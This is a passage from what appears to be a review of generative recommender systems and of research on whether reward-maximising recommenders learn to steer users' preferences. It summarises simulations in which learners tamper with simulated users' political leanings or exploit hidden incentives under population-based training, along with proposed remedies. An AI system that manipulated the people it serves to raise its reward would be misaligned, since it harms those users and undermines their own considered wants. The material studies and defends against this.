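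Yandex, a Russian technology company, tested a single model in place of its music recommender's cascade. *Gryphon-v2* (Lipkina, Tikhonovich and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that reads 2,048 past events once, generates 1,024 semantic IDs, and ranks at most 1,200 tracks with a small module that reuses the model's representation of those events.

The ranking module learns to reproduce the scores that a much larger teacher model gives to tracks during training, without reinforcement learning. The teacher reads up to 8,000 events and is too slow to serve everyone. The generator has just proposed most of the tracks that the teacher scores. When the module trained only on tracks from the logs, it recovered 30% of the ten generator candidates that the teacher scored highest, compared with 57% when it also trained on the generator's proposals.

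In the live test, the old system and Gryphon-v2 each served 8% of eligible users. With Gryphon-v2, 1.41% more people listened for at least seven minutes a day, total listening time was 1.62% higher, and the proportion of unfinished tracks was 9.65% lower. These are large effects for a mature service. Lipkina and colleagues did not measure long-term effects or the variety of artists that people heard.

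On logged data, Gryphon-v2 had ordered tracks less accurately than the old ranking model, scoring 0.589 against 0.614. The live version had trained for longer and received updates every ten minutes, which may partly explain why it did better live. The logs also contained only tracks that the old system had shown.

Training generative recommenders with reinforcement learning is often unstable. *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces many failures to items with below-average rewards. GRPO scales each update by the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, and does not cap that ratio when lowering a probability. If a token's probability has risen from 0.001 to 0.05 and training now has to lower it, the ratio is 50. The push on the token's score is then about 47 times the size of the item's advantage $A_i$, so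 a few such tokens can dominate training.

Their remedy, Gradient-Bounded Policy Optimization (GBPO), limits the push according to the token's current probability. OneRec-V2 also uses it. With the simplest form of GBPO, the push in this example is 0.05 times $A_i$. On reviews from the games shop Steam, five competing methods collapsed in all three of their runs, while GBPO never collapsed.

Stable training did not make reinforcement learning clearly better than imitation. The reward came from a frozen ranking model, and Zheng and colleagues also trained the generator simply to copy that model's preferences. Each approach was ahead on six of twelve accuracy measures. The comparison used one run per method on public shopping data, with histories of at most 20 items, so it is weak evidence about a service like Kuaishou. It still suggests that the simpler method is worth testing before a team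 commits to reinforcement learning.

### What a longer history leaves out

A full history always works as a state, so longer histories fix a fault in earlier systems, which discarded old events that still mattered. They help most with preferences that change slowly. If Alice clicks on politics far more often than Bob, a few dozen articles are enough to tell them apart, even if their first three clicks were identical.

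A user's current mood is harder to infer from a long history. Suppose a user has two moods and a one-in-ten chance of switching between them at each event. What an observation reveals about the current mood then shrinks by a fifth with each later event, so only about 1% of it is left after 20 events. Ten thousand older events may show which moods the user tends to have, but they add almost nothing about the current one.

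Events outside the app leave no record until they change what someone does inside it. When someone loses a job or falls ill, the first few recommendations they see afterward are still based on what they did in the app before.

More years of logs also don't help with items the service never showed. If a user has never seen a jazz recording on the app, the service can only guess from people with similar histories, and if it rarely shows jazz to them, it has little data to guess from. It has to show some jazz to collect that data.

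Language models can add knowledge about the items, such as who directed a film or what has been in the news. Some systems also use them to describe the user. LLMTreeRec, which Yang and colleagues mention, prompts a language model to summarise a user's interests and then infer suitable categories. A person could read and correct such a summary, which is hard to do with 128 vectors. But the summary is generated from the same records, so anything it says about the user beyond those records is a guess.

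The published experiments don't isolate the effect of history length. OneRec's full description of the user raised the predicted chance of a long view by 11% over a version given only the identifiers of 256 well-liked videos, but the full version also had many more kinds of information, and the improvement was in a ranking model's predictions. Gryphon-v2's teacher received four times as many events as its student, but it also trained on a year of data instead of two weeks.

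Larger networks seem to be close to a limit as well. The V2 team fitted a curve to the prediction error of models of different sizes:

$$L(N) = 3.13 + \frac{3660}{N^{0.489}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters. The largest model, with 8 billion, had an error of 3.19, so on the same data even an infinitely large model would reduce the error by only about 0.06. Hidden moods may account for some of the remaining 3.13, but much of it probably comes from the old recommenders' choices, which the model was trying to predict and which no description of the user could fully determine.

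### Whether this is long-run optimisation

Matveev and colleagues argue that systems such as OneRec make the policy consistent with a ranking model and do not optimise long-term reward. The reward formula of the first OneRec supports this. The system generates a video, scores it and updates the policy without using the next state or any later reward, which is equivalent to setting the discount factor of a Markov decision process to zero.

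In the clickbait example, OneRec's method would therefore fail in the same way as a bandit. Suppose it compares one clickbait item with one solid item. For an engaged user the rewards are 1.0 and 0.8, so clickbait gets $A = +1$ and solid content gets $-1$. For a bored user the rewards are 0.3 and 0.2, which give the same values of $A$. The policy would learn to show everyone clickbait, even if it can distinguish engaged users from bored ones.

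In live tests, reinforcement learning improved OneRec's effect on time in the app by 0.49 percentage points when OneRec could choose from only 32 generated videos. The improvement fell to 0.38 points with 128 videos and 0.09 with 512. This decline fits the explanation that training mainly taught the generator to propose videos that the ranking step would have picked anyway, given enough candidates.

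The argument needs adjusting for V2, which learns from real watch time and not only from a ranking model. Its reward is still immediate, and it is measured against the user's own past. Once someone has watched less for long enough, the lower level becomes the standard and ordinary sessions score well again. The V2 team acknowledge that they use rules to link short-term and long-term returns and do not yet let the model optimise long-term value directly. MiniOneRec's basic reward is even more immediate. It is 1 if the generated item is exactly the one the user chose next, and 0 otherwise.

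Generative recommenders can use a longer horizon. The reward model in Yang and colleagues' advertising system, EGA-V2, estimates the total return from a sequence of adverts. Matveev and colleagues' method adds up discounted rewards over a listening session, but it has not been tested live. Both horizons are short compared with the months over which satisfaction changes.

Kuaishou does consider longer-term effects when its engineers choose between versions of OneRec, partly by measuring whether users keep coming back over seven days. This measure rose by 0.05% in the main app with the first version and by a further 0.07% with V2. Choosing versions this way can favour designs that keep users coming back over a week, even though OneRec is not trained to make individual recommendations for that purpose.

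## 2019 to 2023: the argument that long-run reward favours changing the user

When a recommender counts rewards that arrive weeks later, its total reward depends on what the user is like by then, which its recommendations help determine. In the clickbait example, the long-run policy kept users engaged by showing them solid content. The same kind of calculation can also favour changing people in ways they would not have chosen.

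The computer scientist Stuart Russell made this argument widely known. His book *Human Compatible* (2019) considers algorithms that choose social media content to maximise clicks. Russell argues that they can do this more effectively by changing people's preferences, so that their clicks become easier to predict, than by showing them what they already like. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable. He counts the resurgence of fascism among the consequences, but cites no measurements of the effect in that passage. In a later statement to the US Senate, Russell listed this kind of manipulation among the risks from existing AI systems.

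A recommender that maximises clicks gains when users click more often on the best item it can offer them, and people with strong, narrow tastes may do that. Predictability alone is not enough, because a user who never clicks is perfectly predictable but gives the recommender no reward.

The argument has three steps:

1. Recommendations change what some users want or believe. This is a preference shift.
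2. What users want and believe affects how much they click, watch or return later.
3. A policy that maximises reward over a long enough period will therefore cause the shifts that raise later engagement, if they raise it by more than they cost.

The first two steps are claims about people, which evidence could refute. The third follows from the definition of an optimal policy and doesn't require anyone at the company to want the change.

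### A user worth steering

Suppose a user clicks on neutral items with probability 0.4 and on partisan items with probability 0.3. After seeing five partisan items, the user's tastes shift, and they click on partisan items with probability 0.6 from then on. (These figures are invented.) The service can show only neutral items, which is worth $0.4/(1-\gamma)$, or steer the user by showing only partisan items, which is worth

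$$0.3\,(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3 + \gamma^4) + \gamma^5\,\frac{0.6}{1-\gamma}$$

| Discount factor | Neutral items | Partisan items |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| 0.8 | 2.00 | 1.99 |
| 0.9 | 4.00 | 4.77 |
| 0.99 | 40.0 | 58.5 |

With the same user and items, the service leaves the user alone at a discount factor of 0.5 and steers them at 0.9. Steering earns more discounted reward when $\gamma^5 > 1/3$, or $\gamma$ above about 0.80. If the shift took $n$ items, the condition would be $\gamma^n > 1/3$, so a slower shift requires a higher discount factor.

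### Steering without a model of preferences

A service can find this policy without a variable for political taste. The state can be the number of partisan items the user has seen, from zero to five or more, and policy iteration can start from a policy that always shows neutral items. Under that policy, with a discount factor of 0.9, every state is worth 4.0.

In the first round, only the last state changes. Users who have seen five partisan items click on them with probability 0.6, so the policy switches to partisan items in that state and its value rises to 6.0. In the second round, showing a partisan item to someone who has seen four yields 0.3 and leads to the state with value 6.0, for a total of $0.3 + 0.9 \times 6.0 = 5.7$, which is more than 4.0. Each further round carries the gain back one state. After six rounds, the policy shows partisan items to new users too, and the value of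 a new user is 4.77.

The calculation uses only counts and clicks. The reward comes from users' behaviour after the shift, and the Bellman equation assigns it back to the items that caused the shift. But the service needs data on people who have already seen five partisan items, so it would be slow to find the policy if it rarely showed such items.

A company could steer users even if its recommender kept no user state. Suppose it runs an A/B test, randomly assigning each user to a version of the service that shows only neutral items or one that shows only partisan items. Over seven recommendations, the neutral version gets 2.8 clicks per user and the partisan version gets 2.7. Over 30 recommendations, the neutral version gets 12 and the partisan version gets 16.5. A team that keeps whichever version gets more clicks will choose the partisan one if the test runs long enough.

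Russell writes in an endnote that a simple supervised learning algorithm may not have the effect he describes unless the company wraps it in A/B testing. He thinks bandits and reinforcement learning will have it if they represent the user's state or history. That claim seems too strong for bandits, which normally give later clicks no weight.

### Hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether a selection process can make short-sighted learners behave as if they were planning ahead. They use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change in a system's inputs caused by the system's own behaviour. A recommender's inputs come from its users, so they can shift because individual users change their interests or because some kinds of user leave. A news site that promotes inflammatory stories may drive away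 moderate readers, which makes the remaining clicks easier to predict even if nobody changes their mind.

In their terminology, a learner has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour would improve its performance. The incentive is hidden if the learner would not adopt the behaviour even with unlimited capacity and training, and revealed if it would. A myopic recommender may have an incentive to change its users, but its training normally keeps that incentive hidden, because the benefit arrives after the period whose rewards count in training.

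One of their tests is a small game in which the learner's reward depends on its present move and its previous one:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. Steering a user likewise involves a loss now and a larger gain later. Cooperation increases the total discounted reward at any discount factor above 0.5, so a learner with a discount factor of zero should always defect.

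Ordinary learners almost never cooperated. Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth, much like an automated series of A/B tests. In large populations, the learners often cooperated, even though each still trained only on its immediate reward. Learners that had cooperated earlier were receiving the benefits when selection took place, so more of them survived.

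Cooperation appeared even when selection followed every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest this happens because a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated just before, so its current score tends to be higher.

A similar correlation affected Q-learning with a discount factor of zero and no selection process. In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time. This learner keeps one estimate for each move and does not record its previous move. Because it tends to repeat moves, most of its defections follow another defection and earn −0.5, while most of its cooperation follows cooperation and earns 0. Its estimate for cooperating can therefore be at least as high as its estimate for defecting, although defecting always earns 0.5 more on the current step. This gives some support to Russell's remark about bandits, since a learner that ignores future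 reward can still happen to choose moves that increase it.

A second test used prediction instead of rewards. The learner had to guess two random numbers that both average zero, but guessing above 0.5 for one of them removed all variation in the other at the next step. A guess just above 0.5 immediately adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error. Ordinary training kept the guesses near zero, while population-based training often produced learners that distorted one guess to make the next prediction easier.

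They also simulated a news recommender. At each step a user of some type arrived, the system chose which kind of article to put at the top, and the user clicked on something. Seeing an article always raised that type of user's interest in its topic, and users came back more often if the top article suited them. The recommender was a small neural network, and the selection process scored 20 copies of it by how accurately they predicted clicks.

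Over 20 trials, population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner. It also changed users' interests faster and further, and the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. At equal accuracy, population-based training caused more change than ordinary training when accuracy was above 60% and less when it was below, which suggests that only fairly capable systems could make use of the incentive.

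### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans examine recommenders that plan ahead by design. They use the term "user tampering" for changing a user's preferences or opinions to increase long-run reward. They define it with a causal influence diagram, a graph that shows how the system's decisions, its rewards and other variables affect one another.

The simplest diagram of a recommender has one kind of path from a recommendation to a reward. The recommendation $A_t$ affects the recorded state $S_{t+1}$, which contains the user's clicks, and the state determines the reward. As the example of Alice and Bob showed, the record leaves out interests that affect later clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore add a hidden variable, $\theta_t$, for the user's preferences, which creates a second path:

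$$A_t \rightarrow \theta_{t+1} \rightarrow S_{t+2} \rightarrow \text{reward}$$

A system can affect its reward through any variable on a path from its decision to that reward. If some change in the variable would also raise the expected reward, the system has what is called an instrumental goal to make that change. When the variable is the user's state, the system can therefore learn user tampering, though a given system may never do so.

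They say a system exploits user tampering if, in at least one state, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend in a world where recommendations had no effect on preferences. In the steering example, partisan items would stay at 0.3 in such a world, so the service would show neutral items to a new user. At a discount factor of 0.9, the real policy shows partisan items to that user, which counts as exploitation. At 0.5, it shows neutral items in both worlds.

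The test also flags influence that most people would welcome. If boredom counts as part of the hidden preferences, the policy of recommending solid content in the clickbait example also exploits user tampering. This is because clickbait would be the better choice in both states if recommendations could not affect boredom.

Kasirzadeh and Evans distinguish user tampering from a system interfering with its own reward function. Under user tampering, a click earns the same reward before and after the user changes. The user is part of the environment the system acts on, and reinforcement learning systems normally change their environment to earn more reward.

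To see whether a standard method would learn to tamper, they simulated a service that makes 30 political recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Each user has a probability of clicking on each source. For the "strong left" user, this starts at 0.4 for the left-wing source and 0.1 for each of the other two. When left-wing or right-wing users see content from the opposing side, their probability of clicking on their own side's content rises, up to a maximum of 0.75. This rule simplifies a finding by Christopher Bail and colleagues that seeing opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

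Showing the strong-left user a right-wing post instead of a left-wing one lowers expected clicks on that post from 0.4 to 0.1, a loss of 0.3. If the service then shows 15 left-wing posts, total expected clicks still increase if the right-wing post raises the probability of a click on each of them by more than 0.02.

Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a tabular Q-learning system on five kinds of user and ran the finished policy 10,000 times with each. The system's state held only the number of recommendations and clicks for each source. With left-wing users, it mostly showed centrist and left-wing posts in the first quarter of the session, which revealed the user's type. In the second quarter it mainly showed right-wing posts, despite their low click rate. For the second half it switched to left-wing posts, which these users now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It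 left the centrist user's preferences alone, since the simulation gave it no way to polarise them. The same three phases appeared with four kinds of user that were not in the training data.

Steering users added little reward in this simulation. A simple comparison policy collected a similar total by choosing sources at random for the first ten recommendations and then staying with whichever had done best. Some of its random choices would have polarised users, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of steering. Still, the Q-learning system learned the tampering policy every time the researchers retrained it. A system that maximises reward will change users for even a small gain if its reward doesn't penalise doing so.

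For the master's thesis *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022), Sparr trained recommender systems with rewards designed to encourage manipulation of simulated users' political beliefs. Sparr says the thesis is not meant to prove that such manipulation happens now, or that current systems could do it.

### How far simulated preferences moved

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, compared a long-run recommender with a myopic one on the same simulated users. Each user's preference is a direction on a circle, and users value items more when they point the same way. Users gradually adopt preferences that they expect the service to satisfy, an idea taken from an economic model. All users start with preferences near 130 degrees, but those whose preferences move to around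 80 or 270 degrees choose less randomly, so a recommender can get more engagement from them.

The table gives three scores for the items users chose: one based on their preferences at the time, one on their initial preferences, and one on the preferences they would have developed if the service had shown items at random. Each score is a total, averaged over 1,000 simulated histories.

| Preferences used to score the items | Myopic | Long-run |
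|---|---|---|
| At the time of choosing | 5.71 | 7.49 |
| At the start | 1.99 | −0.08 |
| With random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 |

The long-run recommender did about 30% better on engagement, the usual measure, but the items users chose had slightly negative value by the standards they held at the start. The myopic recommender also shifted users' preferences in the same direction, but less strongly. The gap between the first two rows is 3.72 for the myopic recommender and 7.57 for the long-run one.

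In another experiment, Carroll and colleagues trained the long-run recommender on a model of users instead of the simulated users. They fitted the model to 7,500 ten-step histories of only what users saw and chose. With the simulated users, the recommender scored 6.40 when judged by their preferences at the time and −1.24 when judged by their initial preferences. So ordinary logs can contain the information needed to steer users. However, these logs came from a mixture of recommenders, and the researchers gave the model the correct formula for how users choose, which no real service has.

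### Which preferences should count

In the steering example, the 0.6 that justifies the policy comes from a person the policy has already changed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* argues that the same is true of all recommenders trained by reinforcement learning, because they judge each recommendation by the user's reaction at that moment. In its example, Bob at first dislikes conspiracy content so much that showing it to him scores −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later item scores +100. The total is zero after two steps, and over any longer period the best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy content, even though the original Bob would never have wanted to see any.

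The paper also points out that the same policy can seem acceptable when the numbers describe a different situation. If the −100 were a child's first reaction to piano lessons and the +100 were their gratitude as an adult, many people would approve of the policy. The mathematics can identify an incentive to change someone, but judging whether the change is harmful requires deciding which of the person's preferences should count.

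### Simulated users who are easy to steer

The researchers designed each of these simulations so that users could be steered. Krueger and colleagues write that shift happens in their news environment "by construction". Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that opposing views polarise people, and left out influences from outside the platform. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setup in which a long-run recommender would act on its incentive, and that not every real setting will have that property. Like the chocolate and kale model, these simulations can't show how strongly real people respond.

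These experiments are also very small. Carroll and colleagues' recommenders chose among only six kinds of slate, and the counts that Kasirzadeh and Evans used as a state can take about 1.9 million values, few enough to store in a table. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose tabular Q-learning because it provably converges to the best policy, whereas a deep network might have settled on a harmless policy even if tampering with users earned more reward. Their experiment therefore shows what the best policy looks like, but gives little indication of whether the approximate methods used on real platforms would find it.

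This objection means the simulations are not evidence that any particular platform steers its users. The reasoning behind them still holds, because it depends only on whether recommendations change preferences and whether that change increases long-run reward. The simulations also show that, when both are true, standard learning methods can find the steering policy without anyone specifying it.

### Short horizons and weak signals

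A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave as Russell describes but doubts that existing ones do. It argues that making people more predictable is hard, so any gain from doing so would be too small to distinguish from noise and would be outweighed by the gain from showing people what they already like.

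The steering example supports the point about noise. Showing a new user a partisan item is worth 4.77 under the best policy, while showing a neutral item first and steering afterwards is worth $0.4 + 0.9 \times 4.77 \approx 4.69$. A learner would have to detect a difference of less than 2% in total long-run reward, even though five items can change this user. Real changes in satisfaction or opinion may take thousands of items, and earlier work on slowly changing hidden states found that such effects are hard to learn.

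Many deployed systems also have too short a horizon to favour steering users. Zheng and colleagues' news recommender used a discount factor half as large as the one at which steering starts to increase total discounted reward in the example. YouTube's REINFORCE system counted only a few hours of rewards, and OneRec's training ignored later rewards. If changing the user takes 1,000 items, steering increases total discounted reward only when the discount factor is above 0.9989 per item.

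Some systems look further ahead. Kuaishou's retention system, RLUR, used a discount factor of 0.95 between sessions. If losses and gains were in the same proportion as in the example, with one step per session, this factor would favour a shift that took up to 21 sessions. Companies also choose between versions using live tests on millions of people, which can detect changes in retention of less than 0.1%. Comparing two large groups may reveal a difference too small for a learner to find in one user's history.

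The objection is therefore strongest against the idea that current systems plan elaborate campaigns to change individual users, and weaker against the idea that testing gradually selects versions whose users change in profitable ways during the weeks a test lasts. Most tests would not detect changes that take years, so neither the algorithm nor the selection process would favour them.

The forum post also distinguishes changing what people want from telling them what exists. Someone who discovers a new YouTube channel may click on its later videos without their tastes having changed. A log of clicks looks the same in both cases, so a system can gain from either. A rise in clicks after a recommendation therefore does not by itself show that people's preferences changed.

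### Myopic systems also change people

A recommender can influence its users without optimising over a long horizon. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) models a contextual bandit that treats users' preferences as fixed, although its recommendations change them. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems*, call this an observer effect, because the system alters the preferences it is measuring. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, the myopic recommender also shifted users' preferences, by about half as much as the long-run one.

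Banning reinforcement learning would therefore not stop recommenders from shifting preferences, but a long horizon changes who is affected. If users in the steering example differed only in their initial click rate on partisan items, a myopic recommender would show those items only to people who start above 0.4, the click rate for neutral items. A long-run recommender with a discount factor of 0.9 would steer everyone who starts above about 0.11, including many who clearly prefer neutral items.

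A long horizon can also protect users. If five partisan items lowered the click rate on everything to 0.2, a myopic recommender would still show them to someone who started at 0.45. The long-run recommender would not, because that path is worth about 3.0 and neutral items are worth 4.0. Shortening the horizon removes the reason to avoid changes that make people worse off and less engaged, along with the reason to invest in changing them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* also finds that a shorter horizon can create incentives for influence that a longer one would not.

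## From 2020: attempts to stop recommenders from steering users

The simplest way to stop a recommender from gaining by steering its users is to make it ignore later rewards. In the steering example, any discount factor below 0.80 is enough. A service that added up clicks without discounting would not steer the user if it counted seven recommendations or fewer, because the shift takes five recommendations and it takes three more to make up for the clicks lost along the way.

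*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* also proves a converse. Suppose a service can permanently switch a user from one set of preferences to another, and the new set yields a higher average reward than the service could get without the switch. If the horizon is long enough, every optimal policy makes the switch, because the higher reward afterwards outweighs any one-time loss of reward from making it.

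A short horizon also leaves out slow harms, such as the boredom that follows clickbait. In the two invented examples, a discount factor of 0.7 happens to avoid both problems, because solid content beats clickbait above 0.5 and steering increases the discounted reward only above 0.80. If boredom took longer to develop than the change in taste, there might be no such value. To choose its horizon this way, a platform would have to know how fast each effect develops.

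### Swapping learners between users

The training procedure can restore the incentive to steer users even when each learner has a short horizon. Krueger and colleagues found that selecting the best of many short-horizon learners can favour those whose earlier actions improved their current results. Their remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that each learner moves on before it can benefit from the changes it made.

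In the game, cooperating lowers the reward now and raises the next step's reward by more. Suppose one of four learners always cooperates and the other three always defect. If each stays in its own copy, the cooperator receives 0 per step and the defectors receive −0.5, so selection favours the cooperator. With swapping, the cooperator always enters a copy that a defector has just left and receives −1, while the learner that follows the cooperator receives 0.5, so selection removes the cooperator.

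Swapping reduced cooperation almost to the level seen without selection, and Q-learning runs that had cooperated by accident no longer did. The main exception was a population of ten learners with selection after every step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Swapping did not work well in the news simulation. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) reran the simulation in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* and found that swapping slowed learning at first, which reduced the drift in users' interests. But it eventually made the recommenders more accurate. An accurate recommender shows users the same topics more often, which strengthens their interest in those topics, so the drift later increased.

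A company could try something similar by randomly reassigning users each day among the versions it is testing. The users one version had steered would then be spread across all of them. The users it had bored would be too, so the company would miss slow effects like the one YouTube found when it demoted trashy videos.

### Ignoring reward that comes through changed preferences

Farquhar and colleagues propose a more selective remedy that keeps the long horizon but ignores some of the reward. They call part of the state, such as a user's political beliefs, "delicate" if it is hard to say what it should be and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. The designer only has to decide that the system should have no incentive to change those beliefs, not which beliefs are good.

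Let $Z_a$ be the way the user's preferences develop after recommendation $a$, and let $\bar a$ be some default recommendation. An ordinary long-run recommender maximises the expected total reward $U(a, Z_a)$. A path-specific objective replaces it with

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,U(a,\; Z_{\bar a})\,\big]$$

This is the reward from showing $a$ to a user whose preferences develop as if the service had shown $\bar a$.

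In the steering example, suppose the default is neutral items and the discount factor is 0.9. The ordinary calculation values showing only partisan items at 4.77. The path-specific calculation holds the click rate on partisan items at 0.3, which makes them worth 3.0, so neutral items are the better choice at 4.0. Effects through other channels still count. For example, if neutral items made the user return more often, the calculation would include the extra visits.

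A system with a path-specific objective still responds to changes it had no incentive to cause. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that must reach an ice cream before it melts, while a person blocks the short path beside a river. An ordinary learner pushes the person into the river and gets a reward of 10. A learner with a path-specific objective takes the long way round for a reward of 1, but if it knocks the person in by accident, it uses the short path. A recommender with this objective would have no incentive to make users partisan, but it would recommend partisan items to a user who had become partisan, even if its own recommendations had caused the change.

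To score partisan items, the service needs a counterfactual quantity, the clicks of a user who saw those items but whose tastes developed as if they had not. An A/B test can't supply this because the group that sees partisan items also develops the resulting tastes, while the group that sees neutral items develops different ones. No user has the first group's history and the second group's tastes. Farquhar and colleagues point out that, beyond a single step, no experiment can identify these effects without further assumptions.

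They suggest three approximations. A designer can simulate how preferences would develop under a trusted default policy, apply a rule for how preferences usually drift, or assume that preferences stay as they are. Assuming no change requires the least information, but it is wrong about anyone whose tastes would have changed anyway.

The researchers tested all three approximations in the news simulation, with ten types of user and ten types of article. For the version with fixed preferences, the selection step scored each recommender on how well it would have predicted clicks if users had kept their original interests. All three reduced the drift in interests with little loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to the training time. The mix of users changed as fast as before, which was intended because the researchers had not classed loyalty as delicate.

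Some drift remained, and even a recommender that chose at random caused some. Removing the incentive to influence preferences is enough only if they are what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning that a system without that incentive is unlikely to do harm by accident. This fails in one of their examples, where the articles a user finds most interesting may also be the ones that would radicalise them.

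The method also needs a state representation that separates preferences from everything else. The simulation does this by storing interests in one matrix and loyalty in another. A recurrent network's learned vector, or OneRec's 128-vector summary of a user's history, may combine tastes, habits and recent activity in the same numbers, so it isn't obvious which entries to hold fixed.

### Penalising the shift itself

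A path-specific objective neither rewards nor penalises preference shifts, whereas Carroll and colleagues penalise them. They start by training a neural network to estimate each user's preferences from what the user saw and chose. Nobody can observe the true preferences, so they use a formula for how people choose to turn the network's estimates into predicted choices, then adjust the network until those predictions match the recorded choices.

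Designers can then simulate a new recommender before launch to forecast how it would shift users' preferences. The network estimates a user's preferences, the new recommender picks a slate, the formula simulates a choice, and the process repeats with that choice added to the history.

Next, the designers need to say which movements are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues don't try to define good shifts. They name a few they trust, call them "safe", and treat large departures from them as suspect. One safe option is for preferences to stay where they started. Another is "natural" drift, which they approximate by how preferences would move if the service recommended items at random. If $x_t$ is the item the user chooses and $u_t$ their preferences at that time, the recommender maximises the expected sum of

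$$x_t \cdot u_t \;+\; \nu_1\, x_t \cdot u_0 \;+\; \nu_2\, x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{random}}$$

The terms score the same item by the user's current, initial and natural preferences, and the experiments gave all three equal weight.

Suppose a user's preferences start at 130 degrees on the circle, would have drifted naturally to 110 degrees under random recommendations, and have moved to 270 degrees under the recommender's influence. An item at 270 degrees scores 1 by the current preferences, −0.77 by the initial ones and −0.94 by the natural ones, for a total of −0.71. If the recommender had left the user at 130 degrees and shown an item there, the total would have been 2.94.

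The penalty raised the score of items chosen under the long-run recommender from −0.1 to 6.2 by users' initial preferences, and from −1.1 to 4.6 by their natural preferences. The sum of all three scores rose from 6.3 to 16.1. Some of that rise was inevitable because training now maximised the sum. A myopic recommender with the same penalty reached only 12.9, so optimising for the long run helped the system avoid preference shifts as well as cause them.

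Engagement fell by about 30%, from 7.5 to 5.3, which is below the 5.7 of an ordinary myopic recommender. Carroll and colleagues call the drop slight, but it is far larger than the fractions of a percent that platforms usually gain in live tests.

The penalty's effectiveness depends on how accurately a hidden preference can be estimated. When Carroll and colleagues trained the long-run recommender on the learned model without a penalty, the model estimated the recommender's summed score at 7.2, but the true score was 3.4. Judged by natural preferences, the estimated score was 1.5 and the true score was −1.8. For the penalised recommender, the estimate of 15.2 was close to the true 15.5. The model ranked the two recommenders correctly but substantially underestimated the harm done by the unpenalised one.

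Real services would also have to guess the formula that turns preferences into choices. When Carroll and colleagues tried a somewhat wrong one, it did little damage, and the error was detectable because it made predictions of users' choices worse. Other errors can't be detected this way. In a standard choice formula, the probability of picking the better of two items is $1/(1+e^{-\beta d})$, where $d$ is how much more the user values it and $\beta$ is how consistently the user acts on that preference. If the probability rises from 0.62 to 0.88, $d$ may have risen from 0.5 to 2 while $\beta$ stayed at 1, a large shift in preference. Or $d$ may have stayed at 0.5 while $\beta$ rose from 1 to 4, meaning that the user wants the same things but chooses less randomly. Choices depend only on the product $\beta d$, so no amount of click data can distinguish the two explanations.

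Other shifts don't affect clicks. If Bob starts to read political articles out of interest instead of for his friends' photos, his record may look the same as before, in which case the estimated shift is zero.

### When clicks conflict with considered wants

A service can misjudge what people want even when their preferences never change. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has finished the crisps and refills the bowl, although the guest may have been hoping someone would take it away.

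Kleinberg and colleagues model each user as having an impulsive side, system 1, and a deliberate side, system 2, whose wants they take as the user's real ones. Each item is worth $v$ on average to system 2, and the time it takes is worth $W$. After each item, system 2 still wants more with probability $q$. But with probability $p$ an item appeals to system 1, and the user then goes on to the next item without deciding to. They call $p$ the content's "moreishness".

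A visit therefore has two phases. System 2 gets value from $1/(1-q)$ items on average, and then system 1 keeps the user there for another $p/(1-p)$ items that are worth nothing to system 2. The expected length of a visit and its net benefit to the user are

$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad S = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

If $S$ would be negative, the user foresees this through system 2 and stays away. The table uses $v = 3$, $W = 1$ and $q = 0.8$.

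| Moreishness $p$ | Items per visit | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

If a platform makes its content steadily more moreish, visits get longer until the user suddenly quits. The platform can't foresee this from session length, which also rises when content improves. For example, visits average ten items if $q$ rises to 0.9 with no moreishness, which gives a net benefit of 20. They also average ten items if $p$ rises to 0.83 with $q$ still at 0.8, but the net benefit is then only 5.

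In the terms of a Markov decision process, whether system 2 wants to stop is a hidden state that the log omits. A longer history of clicks would not reveal it directly, because the user behaves the same way while system 1 is in control. The platform's only goal in this model is to make users happy, and it fails because of how it infers what they want.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people after a visit how worthwhile it was. If satisfaction first rises with the length of the visit and then falls, the content is probably valuable but also hard to stop consuming. A platform could also ask people how long they want to spend. In the row where $p$ is 0.8, users want five items and consume nine. Minimising this difference would be a poor goal in itself, since it is also zero for someone who never visits.

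### What platforms report about asking users

Many platforms survey users about individual items. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, five of which already used such surveys in their ranking. Few users answer, so a platform trains a model to predict how everyone else would have answered. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions account for about 4% of the variation in actual answers.

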